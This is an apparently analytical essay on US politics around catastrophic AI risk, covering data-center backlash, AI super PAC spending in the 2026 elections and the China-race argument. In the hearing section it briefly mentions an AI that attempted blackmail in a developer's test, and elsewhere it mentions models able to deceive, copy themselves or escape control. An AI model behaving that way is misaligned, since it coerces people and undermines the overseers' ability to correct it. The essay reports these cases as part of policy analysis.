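Some evidence suggests that the two concerns are linked. At the webinar, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers, and that AI executives had added to that anxiety with their public warnings. Mamo said the voters he met felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one particular thing AI was doing. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups described data centers as "soulless" buildings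 where nobody works, and few changed their minds when told that the buildings support services like GPS and Netflix. Voters who already feel powerless may find it easier to believe that people could lose control of an AI system, though that is a different idea.

Voters may also support measures beyond zoning. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. The electorate hardly voted on AI but still wanted action against the industry, and an official could respond with safety rules as easily as with rules on electricity.

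But people who oppose a nearby data center often don't want to pause AI development. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quoted a CNBC poll that asked supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement about both issues. Nearly 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent favored a pause. Yet 40 percent opposed a data center within ten miles of their home, and 29 percent supported one. At least 13 percent of the group must therefore have opposed a nearby data center without favoring a pause, and the real share is probably higher. The group is more favorable to AI than most voters, so the gap between the two positions may be smaller among Democrats, 80 percent of whom opposed a nearby data center.

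The 15 percent in the TrueDot survey who chose harm from AI as their main worry about data centers are the most likely to connect the buildings with catastrophic risk, but "harm" could mean lost jobs or faked videos as easily as extinction. A campaigner could try to persuade the rest by explaining what the computers inside are for. Bernie Sanders already combines electricity use and loss of control in his case against the industry. But an official can satisfy people who are angry about power bills without doing anything about extinction. A company that pays for its own power plant, recycles its water and builds in a county that wants the tax revenue can resolve most of the complaints without making the models it trains there any safer.

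## Tech money in campaigns

Officials who think voters would tolerate a warning about extinction may still fear that someone will pay to defeat them. Technology companies, their executives and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Their money could keep members of Congress quiet through donations, the threat of attack ads, or lobbying, and each would silence different people.

Donations may buy access. If donors get meetings that other people don't, officials hear more from the industry than from its critics. The officials who take the most industry money would then probably say the least about catastrophic risk.

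The threat of attack ads works differently, because a super PAC can silence a member without spending anything if the member keeps quiet to avoid the ads. In that case, the quietest members would probably be those with the most to lose, such as those facing a close election or a strong primary challenger, even if they took no money from the industry. Members about to retire would probably speak freely.

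Lobbyists also supply information. An aide with six hours a week for AI will welcome a clear memo from a company, and that memo is more likely to cover jobs or China than loss of control. Members with no expert of their own are therefore probably the least likely to talk about loss of control, though they wouldn't feel that anyone had silenced them.

### What donors get

The effect of donations on politicians' positions is hard to measure because donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them. A legislator who takes money from AI investors and opposes AI rules may have opposed the rules before receiving the money.

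An experiment can get around this problem. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes one from the summer of 2013, when CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. The group emailed the schedulers of 191 House members, all from one party, who had not cosponsored the bill. It asked each office to meet about a dozen local people who had all given money to political campaigns. The emails were the same except that those sent to 64 randomly chosen offices called these people donors, while those sent to the other 127 called them constituents.

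Donors were no more likely to get a meeting (about half of the offices in each group agreed to one), but they met more senior people. Eight of the 64 offices that read about donors offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. If other senior aides are included, the shares rise to 18.8 percent and 5.5 percent.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, though its exact size is uncertain because it is based on so few meetings. The email did not say that the donors had given to the member receiving it, so a large donation to that member would probably secure more access. But the experiment did not show that donors won more support for the bill. Only nine members cosponsored it during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups.

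In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested whether cities in five states complied more readily with public records requests from donors, and found no evidence that they did. The result may not apply to meetings with members of Congress, who can turn down any meeting, because the law obliges cities to answer records requests.

Evidence that donations change policy is weaker still. In *Quid Pro Quo?*, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch compared companies whose favored candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost. If donations bought valuable favors, the first group should have gained in market value. On average it didn't, which surprised the researchers, according to Kellogg Insight (2017). *Either with Us or Against Us* notes that scholars have struggled to show that contributions change how members of Congress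 vote, and that companies may give for other reasons, such as helping candidates their executives like.

The University of Cincinnati's more recent *Companies see up to 700% return on political investments* (2026) points the other way. It describes research on federal stimulus money, which the government handed out so suddenly that other explanations for who received it are easier to rule out. The two findings may be compatible. A company that gave $10,000 and got back $70,000 would have earned 700 percent, but $70,000 would not noticeably change the share price of a company worth billions. The 700 percent is also the highest return, not the typical one.

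Donations therefore seem to get people heard, and sometimes to bring in money, but neither effect would obviously stop a member from talking about extinction. A member who meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may even come away more worried, since all three signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

Lobbying is the hardest of the three to test. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that legislators need electoral support and useful information, and give their limited time to people who offer either. The study relies on records of lobbying for foreign clients, whose agents must report their contacts in detail. Lobbyists for American companies don't have to say which offices they visited, so outsiders can't check whether the members they briefed became quieter about AI risk.

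### The crypto precedent

The cryptocurrency industry showed other industries how to use the threat of attack ads. Companies such as Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fund the industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee.

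Brown lost, and Fairshake took the credit, as White recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, drew the lesson that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", as quoted in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

The super PAC's method is to raise a huge sum, publicly punish a few opponents, and reward friends in both parties. A made-up example shows how this can influence politicians it never targets. Suppose that a member of Congress who speaks out has a one-in-20 chance of becoming the next target, and that a $10 million campaign would cut a target's chance of reelection by 20 percentage points. Speaking out would then lower the member's chance of reelection by one point on average. That is a small drop, but few people vote based on extinction risk, so the member would gain almost nothing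 to offset it. A group with $100 million can pay for only ten such campaigns, but all 535 members can worry that they will be among the targets.

The threat depends on what members believe the money can do, and Brown's defeat was poor evidence of the money's effect. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, while Brown lost by less than four. Brown ran far ahead of his party, but he might still have lost if Fairshake had not spent against him.

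In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat against the Republican Jon Husted. The crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him, the most it has ever spent on one race, and he won. Like the first result, this one doesn't clearly show how much the spending mattered. Brown had lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a very good one for Democrats, and he had a new line of attack, calling Husted "the face of data centers", as Newton reported in *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026).

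Fairshake's wider record is a better guide. The network told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million went to losing efforts. Fairshake had made itself look more powerful than it was by giving modest sums to candidates who were going to win anyway.

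Crypto money did better in primaries than in the general election. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that went to the winning side. In the general election, Fairshake lost three of its four competitive races. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't rely on party labels and may pay more attention to ads. An official whose seat is safe in the general election therefore still has reason to fear this kind of money in a primary.

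### Leading the Future, Public First and Alex Bores

In August 2025, the super PAC network Leading the Future brought the crypto industry's method to AI. It wants light federal rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, a rival network with Anthropic as a major funder, began a few months later and backs candidates who favor stronger safeguards. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

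Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first big target. Bores, a former computer engineer in the New York State Assembly, had led the effort to pass the RAISE Act. The law requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people, such as an engineered virus. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) that Leading the Future opposed his original bill and accepted the weaker version that became law, but still targeted him. He was running for the House in New York's 12th District, a wealthy and very liberal part of Manhattan where the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, would effectively decide the seat.

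The network's ads could attack Bores without defending the AI industry. They criticized him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company that works for US immigration authorities, and the charge was damaging in that district. Bores said he had quit Palantir because of its immigration work, and one of the network's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had cofounded the company. In its public statements, Leading the Future called Bores's views extreme and said that Anthropic was trying to buy him a seat.

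Bores used the attacks to raise his profile. In an op-ed listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* page (2026), he argued that his race would show every other politician whether anyone could challenge AI companies. The attacks also brought him allies. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million and said he got involved because OpenAI had threatened to make examples of candidates.

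Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. With 87 percent of ballots counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent and Bores 35 percent, a gap of 4,284 votes, according to Strauss (2026), *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*. Bores would have led if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead, so $8 million of attack ads could have changed the result.

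Several other things could also explain the result. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman who had represented part of Manhattan since 1992, supported Lasher, as did Governor Kathy Hochul, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and most of the West Side's political establishment. Bores also faced attacks over the money spent on his behalf. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate and a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told him that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". The ads for Bores may have won him votes, or they may have made Schlossberg's criticism more convincing.

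Leading the Future's campaign against the author of the RAISE Act helped elect Lasher, who had supported the law and campaigned on AI safety himself. Before the vote, Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, said of Lasher, "He's very good on AI issues too," and added, "We win either way." A cautious official could still conclude that leading on AI safety attracts $8 million in attacks and that quietly voting for it does not.

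### The November results

After the New York primary, the AI networks became more careful. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries. But five days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in that election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The table uses Gage's account of the results and leaves out the group's wins in safe seats.

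| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz | Lost: Buckhout, Flint, Graham |
| Public First | Won: Brooks, Poindexter, Rutinel, Wiener | Won: Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Mealer, Singer |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so party alone predicted 12 of the 13 results. The network that paid for the ads was a much weaker predictor. The two networks opposed each other in Florida's 25th District, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First.

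Two other groups campaigned against candidates they saw as friendly to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance raises money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". A former aide to Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates and Tomorrow Together opposed six, and all of them lost. Both groups opposed Husted, so they had ten targets in total.

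Nine of the ten targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, largely because of the war in Iran and rising costs, according to *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026). The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat is harder to explain by a Democratic wave. But one race is too little evidence to show what effect the groups' money had.

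Wins and losses alone can't distinguish the effect of the money from the effect of the wave. A better test would compare the Republicans these groups attacked with Republicans in similar districts whom they left alone. If the targets' vote share fell more since the previous election than the others' did, the attacks probably hurt them. A similar comparison could show whether Leading the Future helped Graham, who might have lost by more without it.

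### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI spending in the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they measure different things.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Gage | Spending for or against candidates that AI super PACs had reported by November 6 |
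| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, from a tracker that White runs |
| $250 million | White | AI and crypto super PACs together |

Most of the largest figure is crypto money. White put crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million from the same tracker. The remaining gap of almost $7 million between the two AI totals probably reflects which groups each tracker includes and when it last updated its records. Reports on Darline Graham's race differ in the same way, putting the AI money behind her at $3.2 million, $4.1 million or $4.8 million.

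Trackers also disagree about what counts as a win. White's *Election results* page scores primary spending by who won the primary, so a super PAC can be credited with a win even if its candidate loses in November. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's successful primary campaign in North Carolina, but she lost the general election.

These totals leave out some of the industry's political spending. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election, but Gage counts only $27.9 million in reported spending on candidates by its side. Some of the starting sum may have been pledges that donors had not yet paid. The rest of the difference probably went to staff, consultants and ads about AI policy that didn't tell anyone how to vote. Super PACs don't report these expenses as spending on candidates, but the ads could still influence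 what officials think is safe to say.

### Do members with industry money say less?

A direct test would compare each member's public statements with the industry's donations to them and spending in their races, then look for changes after Leading the Future began. It would also have to account for party, since Republicans were friendlier to the industry before this money arrived. White's tracker has much of the spending data, and *What Washington Says About AGI* has scores for members' statements up to January 2026. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that money is not the main cause of the silence.

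Few members of Congress spoke of AI as a catastrophic risk even before the AI super PACs existed. The Senate's 2024 road map on AI mentioned existential risk only once, and Leading the Future did not form until August 2025. Its threats may have helped keep the number of such members low since then, but they can't explain why it was low before. Donations or lobbying might explain that, since technology companies had been doing both for years.

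The threat of super PAC spending only loosely explains which members speak. Bernie Sanders won a new six-year term in 2024 and has little to fear from it. Don Beyer, Ted Lieu and Brad Sherman represent districts that Democrats win easily. But most House members have safe seats, and nearly all of them are silent. Fear of a primary challenge could explain their silence, but so could any of the other reasons.

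Tech-funded groups also don't consistently oppose candidates who warn of catastrophe. In the Illinois Senate primary, crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton, whose leading rival was Raja Krishnamoorthi, the congressman who had shown the *Matrix* clip. Groups on the safety side sometimes support candidates who don't share their fears. Public First spent $263,000 to support Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom the January analysis listed among those worried mainly about China. Public First also supports limits on selling advanced chips abroad, which helps explain the choice. A member can therefore win the network's support without mentioning extinction.

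Bores's case suggests that the industry punishes politicians more for writing laws than for what they say. Leading the Future targeted him for writing the RAISE Act, whose threshold of 50 injured people is far below human extinction. The network might have ignored a member who gave a speech about superintelligence but sponsored no bill. The threat of attack ads therefore better explains why so few members lead on AI bills than why so few say that AI could kill everyone. The two overlap, since a member who doesn't plan to propose a law has less reason to explain why one is needed.

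### Money on both sides

So much tech money now supports regulation that the claim that it silences Congress is harder to defend. By Gage's count, groups that favored stronger safeguards or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million on candidates, compared with $27.9 million on the other side. An official who takes up AI safety can expect both attacks and help. In the made-up example, if supportive spending halved the damage from an attack, the member would lose half a point for speaking out instead of a full point.

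But much of the help comes from Anthropic, an AI company that had given $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm by June and $40 million by November. Anthropic sells the same kind of product as OpenAI and could gain from rules that burden smaller competitors. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, said that "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" had spent millions to send Bores to Congress.

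Carson denies that Public First is Anthropic's tool. He told Brown and colleagues that it had raised $30 million from nonprofit organizations before Anthropic gave anything, and described the contest as between "two philosophical movements". Sledge reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The donation can still help campaigns indirectly, because using it to pay for other work leaves the group more of its other money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the network's political committees.

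Anthropic may sincerely want the rules and also profit from them. For an official, its motives matter less than how the support looks. An official who says that AI could kill everyone, and then accepts help from a company that says the same thing while building AI, makes it easy for opponents to question the warning. Money that makes a warning less risky electorally can also make it less credible. To avoid this, an official can publicly turn down the company's support, but can't stop a super PAC from buying ads.

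### What would weaken the deterrent

Brown's victory has probably weakened the threat already. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress depended on lawmakers fearing it, and that they now have much less reason to. The new Congress will also include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed. His election is evidence that a politician can write an ambitious AI bill and still win higher office. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

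The threat would weaken further if attack ads from AI companies started to hurt the candidates they were meant to help. Andrews's nickname for her opponent shows how a campaign might make such ads backfire, and Guardrails Alliance wants to make this routine. But voters would need to know who paid for the ads, and the networks' names make that difficult. Leading the Future's groups include "Think Big" and "American Mission", Public First's are "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values", and none of these names mentions AI.

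Leading the Future says it is committed for several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Its remaining $20 million would have the most effect in low-turnout primaries, where a Democratic wave can't protect a Democrat. Members would probably be most reassured if a colleague who had warned of extinction survived a well-funded primary attack. For now, the best-known AI case is Bores, who lost even though super PACs spent more supporting him than opposing him.

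## The charge of ceding ground to China

An official with no reason to fear attack ads may still fear being accused of helping China, a charge that is easy for an opponent to make. On September 28, 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson told Fox Business Network that Congress should neither pause AI nor "hyper-regulate" it, "because we'll lose the race to China". KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story, also quotes Donald Trump saying a day later that America was ahead and that he wanted to "keep it that way".

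The argument behind the accusation has four premises:

1. Restraint would slow American companies more than Chinese ones.
2. The country that leads in AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk of losing control of AI.
4. Nobody could verify an agreement under which both countries slowed down.

The argument depends on all four premises. If restraint set America back only a little, if a Chinese lead were brief or bearable, or if both countries could slow down together, a member could support caution without giving up anything important. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true and the four are independent, the whole argument has only about a 41 percent chance of being true. But members can fear the argument even if they don't believe it.

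### Would restraint slow America more?

An American AI law would bind American companies, but China would not have to adopt it. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, made this case at a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he said that too much emphasis on safety could slow America down and that China was having no parallel conversation. Even people who favor caution accept part of this argument. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

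The best objection to this charge is that Chinese companies may depend on American progress. Suppose they are nine months behind and American companies stop for a year. If the Chinese companies do their own research at the usual pace, they finish the year three months ahead. If they can only copy, they catch up after nine months and then have nothing left to copy. Mowshowitz argued that America also can't pull away from a fast follower by speeding up, because the follower speeds up too. Chinese companies presumably do some of both, and even a short pause would shrink the American lead.

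China also needs chips. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told the hearing that China was several years behind ASML, the Dutch company that leads in chipmaking machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads in advanced chips. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Washington kept the best chips out of China while slowing American AI companies, the United States might keep most of its lead, though export controls take time to work.

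Some safety rules would also hold companies back more than others. Clark compared safety to airbags and seat belts, which helped carmakers sell more cars. That comparison is a reasonable defense of testing a model before release, but not of banning superintelligence, because a ban would leave companies with no such product to sell.

### How long would a lead last?

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become "the superpower of the 21st century" and set the rules for everyone else. The best reason to believe this is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose one country's AI systems become able to make research ten times faster three months before its rival's do. The leader would make 30 months of ordinary progress in that time, which might be enough for it to break into the rival's networks or protect its own.

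But unless the leader stopped it, the rival would get the boost three months later, or sooner if it stole the leader's model. New weapons also take time to build and test, however quickly an AI can design them. And neither country can win the contest for good if it is an "indefinite race", as Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks have described it, according to Banks's office.

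A small lead would matter most once AI can do its own research, but that is also one of the most dangerous situations, because developers could lose control of the AI while pursuing the lead. When Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what China must not be allowed to do, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, named AI that does its own research. Clark had just warned that nobody would want an AI capable of blackmail to design its successor, and Anthropic's own AI had attempted blackmail in a test.

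### Is a Chinese lead worse than losing control?

Nancy Mace stated this premise most directly when she said that all other risks "will seem tame by comparison" if America falls behind China. One reason to agree is that people can see how Beijing treats its critics, whereas no AI has ever taken over a country. A government with far better AI than anyone else might also be impossible to overthrow, which could make its rule nearly as permanent as extinction.

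Whether racing China makes sense depends on how bad it would be to lose control of AI or to let China lead, and on how much caution changes the likelihood of each. Suppose caution would cut the chance of losing control from 10 to 7 percent but raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 to 40 percent. Racing is then the better choice only if a Chinese lead is more than 15 percent as bad as losing control, because the 3-point drop in one risk is 15 percent of the 20-point rise in the other. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to resemble the Cold War might put it below 15 percent, while someone who expects permanent tyranny would put it far above.

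The numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. They are also compatible with a stronger version of Mace's view. The 7 percent has to include the chance that a Chinese system escapes control, because that system would threaten Americans too. If China would be much more reckless in the lead than America would be, American caution might not reduce the total danger.

The best objection to the charge of ceding ground to China is that the kind of extinction some critics fear would devastate China and the United States alike, as analysts told ABC News. Winning the race would not protect a country that then lost control of its AI, while people who lost the race to China would at least be alive to recover.

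### Could anyone verify an agreement?

Satellite photographs can reveal missile silos but not what a computer is calculating. An AI model is a file that people can copy and hide, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of skill. Each government would also have a strong motive to cheat on an agreement. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

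The best reply is that inspectors could monitor the hardware. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centers that use a lot of power. At the June 2025 hearing, a discussion of chip smuggling led to comparisons with nuclear materials, which inspectors already track. Inspectors also wouldn't have to catch every violation immediately. If a secret project needed a year to gain a dangerous lead and inspectors usually found such projects within four months, the other country would have time to respond.

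A member of Congress who supports chip controls to protect America's lead may be making a later agreement harder to check. Outsiders can count the chips China imports more easily than the chips it makes, and Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own.

No agreement between the United States and China limits the development of advanced AI, so nobody has tested whether compliance with such a limit could be verified. Verification may turn out to be impossible, but people who rule out negotiations for that reason are assuming the answer.

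### Why the accusation works

A legislator who supports an AI safety law takes a political risk. If a Chinese company released an impressive model a month later, an opponent could blame the law, while nobody would see a catastrophe the law had prevented. The accusation also shifts the debate from engineering, which few legislators feel confident discussing, to loyalty and strength, which they have years of practice discussing.

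*What Washington Says About AGI* reports, without giving a percentage, that most members of Congress who talk about AI are already thinking about China. It also found that the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus on China alone. Democrats such as Elissa Slotkin and Torres use the China argument too.

At the hearing, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, pointed out that some of Anthropic's staff had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy, the foundation concerned about extinction, and in the Biden administration. She asked how the company managed possible conflicts of interest and kept everyone "on that same page". Clark answered that Anthropic's goal was simple: "Win the race and make technology that can be relied on". Mowshowitz, who thinks Clark holds back what his company knows about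 the danger, found the answer deeply disappointing. If an executive whose company warns about catastrophe feels he has to put winning first, a member of Congress facing voters probably feels even more pressure to do so.

The China argument also leads some members to support regulation. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress oversight of chip exports, and Banks's GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to countries under an arms embargo. Both bills restrict Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies. Banks justified them by saying that in a war "you don't give your enemy your best weapons", and Mast called America the superhero in the contest and China the supervillain. Concern about China therefore helps people who want to slow Chinese companies, but it hurts those who want to slow American ones and makes it hard for a member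 to argue for slowing both.

### Two races

Beall warned the hearing about extinction while still taking competition with China seriously. He said that America was in two races. The first is for commercial, military and political advantage, and he wanted America to win it by building faster, regulating less and protecting its technology better. The second is the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He thought no country could win that race, only survive it. He therefore favored a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and perhaps a treaty if the two governments could find a way to verify it.

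The distinction lets a member be tough on China and cautious about superintelligence in the same speech. Its weakness is that both races depend on the same chips, researchers and companies. A company that builds a better model to win the commercial race has also taken a step toward superintelligence, so at some point a government would have to limit the commercial race that Beall wants to win.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, took a similar approach near the end of the hearing when she asked whether any country might lose control of its AI systems, a question that applied to the United States as much as to China. Raja Krishnamoorthi said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe", and that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values.

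The reply has had little visible success with members who worry mainly about China. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that members were scared and that losing the race could "trigger a global crisis". He heard Clark argue that safety and speed go together, then turned to Mahnken, who told him they might not. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like the Geneva Conventions for AI, but mainly to limit "what our adversaries might do". Moran came closest to accepting both races, since he asked about AI that does its own research and about where to stop China.

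Seven months later, in the January 2026 count, seven members were still worried only or mostly about losing to China. In a letter that May, Banks asked for tests for loss of control but rejected arms control with Beijing. He and Moran now worry about loss of control as well as losing to China. That may still be progress for people who share Beall's view, because a member can support government tests for loss of control without agreeing to slow down.

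### What polls say about speed

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 17–20, 2026, found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. At least 18 percent, therefore, were worried but didn't say a slowdown would be good. KSL's account of the results doesn't mention China in connection with either answer.

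Public support for slowing AI could depend heavily on whether the poll question mentions China. One pollster might ask, "Should the United States slow AI development to make it safer?" Another might ask, "Should the United States slow AI development even if China takes the lead?" Both questions are fair, but the first mentions only a benefit and the second only a drawback. The word "slow" is also unclear, since some people may picture the whole world slowing down and others only the United States.

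Poll questions can also let people avoid the choice. In the CNBC poll of Trump's MAGA supporters, respondents could choose continued development while Congress worked on regulations, and twice as many chose that as chose a pause. This doesn't contradict the Reuters/Ipsos result, because the two polls had different questions and respondents. A cautious member of Congress would conclude that safety rules are popular, but that voters might stop supporting a slowdown after seeing an opponent's ad about China.

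### Washington and Beijing start talking

The American and Chinese governments held official talks about AI risk in 2026, which makes it harder to argue that China will never discuss the subject. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a Beijing summit in May to start a new round of AI safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued such talks would show Washington what China could do and where it was vulnerable. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

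When Xi visited the White House on September 24, he said that AI "must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described the meeting as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. But Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

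The visit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name is less dramatic than it sounds, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The agreement didn't end the accusation of ceding ground to China. Johnson made his remark about losing the race three days later, and the day after that Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI.

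Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump softened a little after the midterms. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He also said that day he would not allow strong regulation of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported both remarks and said Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting.

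Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports only that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Keeping a person involved in military decisions would not stop a company from losing control of a model it is training. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

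### What Chinese officials mean by control

Xi's phrase "under human control" could refer to loss of control, to criminals misusing AI, or to the Communist Party's control over what AI tells people. Earlier Chinese statements support all three readings. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public remarks by experts and officials in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University warned in a paper that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would end in catastrophe by default. A Chinese technical standard included a caution to companies about models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also listed content that could encourage the overthrow of the socialist system as a main security risk.

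Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are in China. It does show that Mahnken was too sweeping when he said China had no parallel conversation. China and the United States also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other nations. It named "unintended issues of control" as a risk of the most advanced AI. None of this shows that China would slow down if America did. An American official can still point out that Xi has publicly called for human control of AI, which makes it harder to dismiss the worry as one that only American campaigners hold.

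### What would weaken the charge

An agreement that both the United States and China could verify would do the most to weaken this charge. China would have to slow down too, so restraint would no longer favor it, and nobody could say that verification was impossible. Bernie Sanders asked Trump in September to negotiate a "comprehensive" AI treaty with Xi and compared it to the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). Republicans could hardly call Reagan's agreement weak. But the 1987 treaty worked partly because inspectors could visit bases and watch crews destroy missiles, and chips are the only part of AI that is as easy to count.

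The current talks are a long way from such a treaty. A warning channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, and exchanging test methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them. The two governments might next let experts from each country watch the other test a model, or declare their largest data centers and allow a few visits. Members could cite even a small arrangement if it had once caught a violation.

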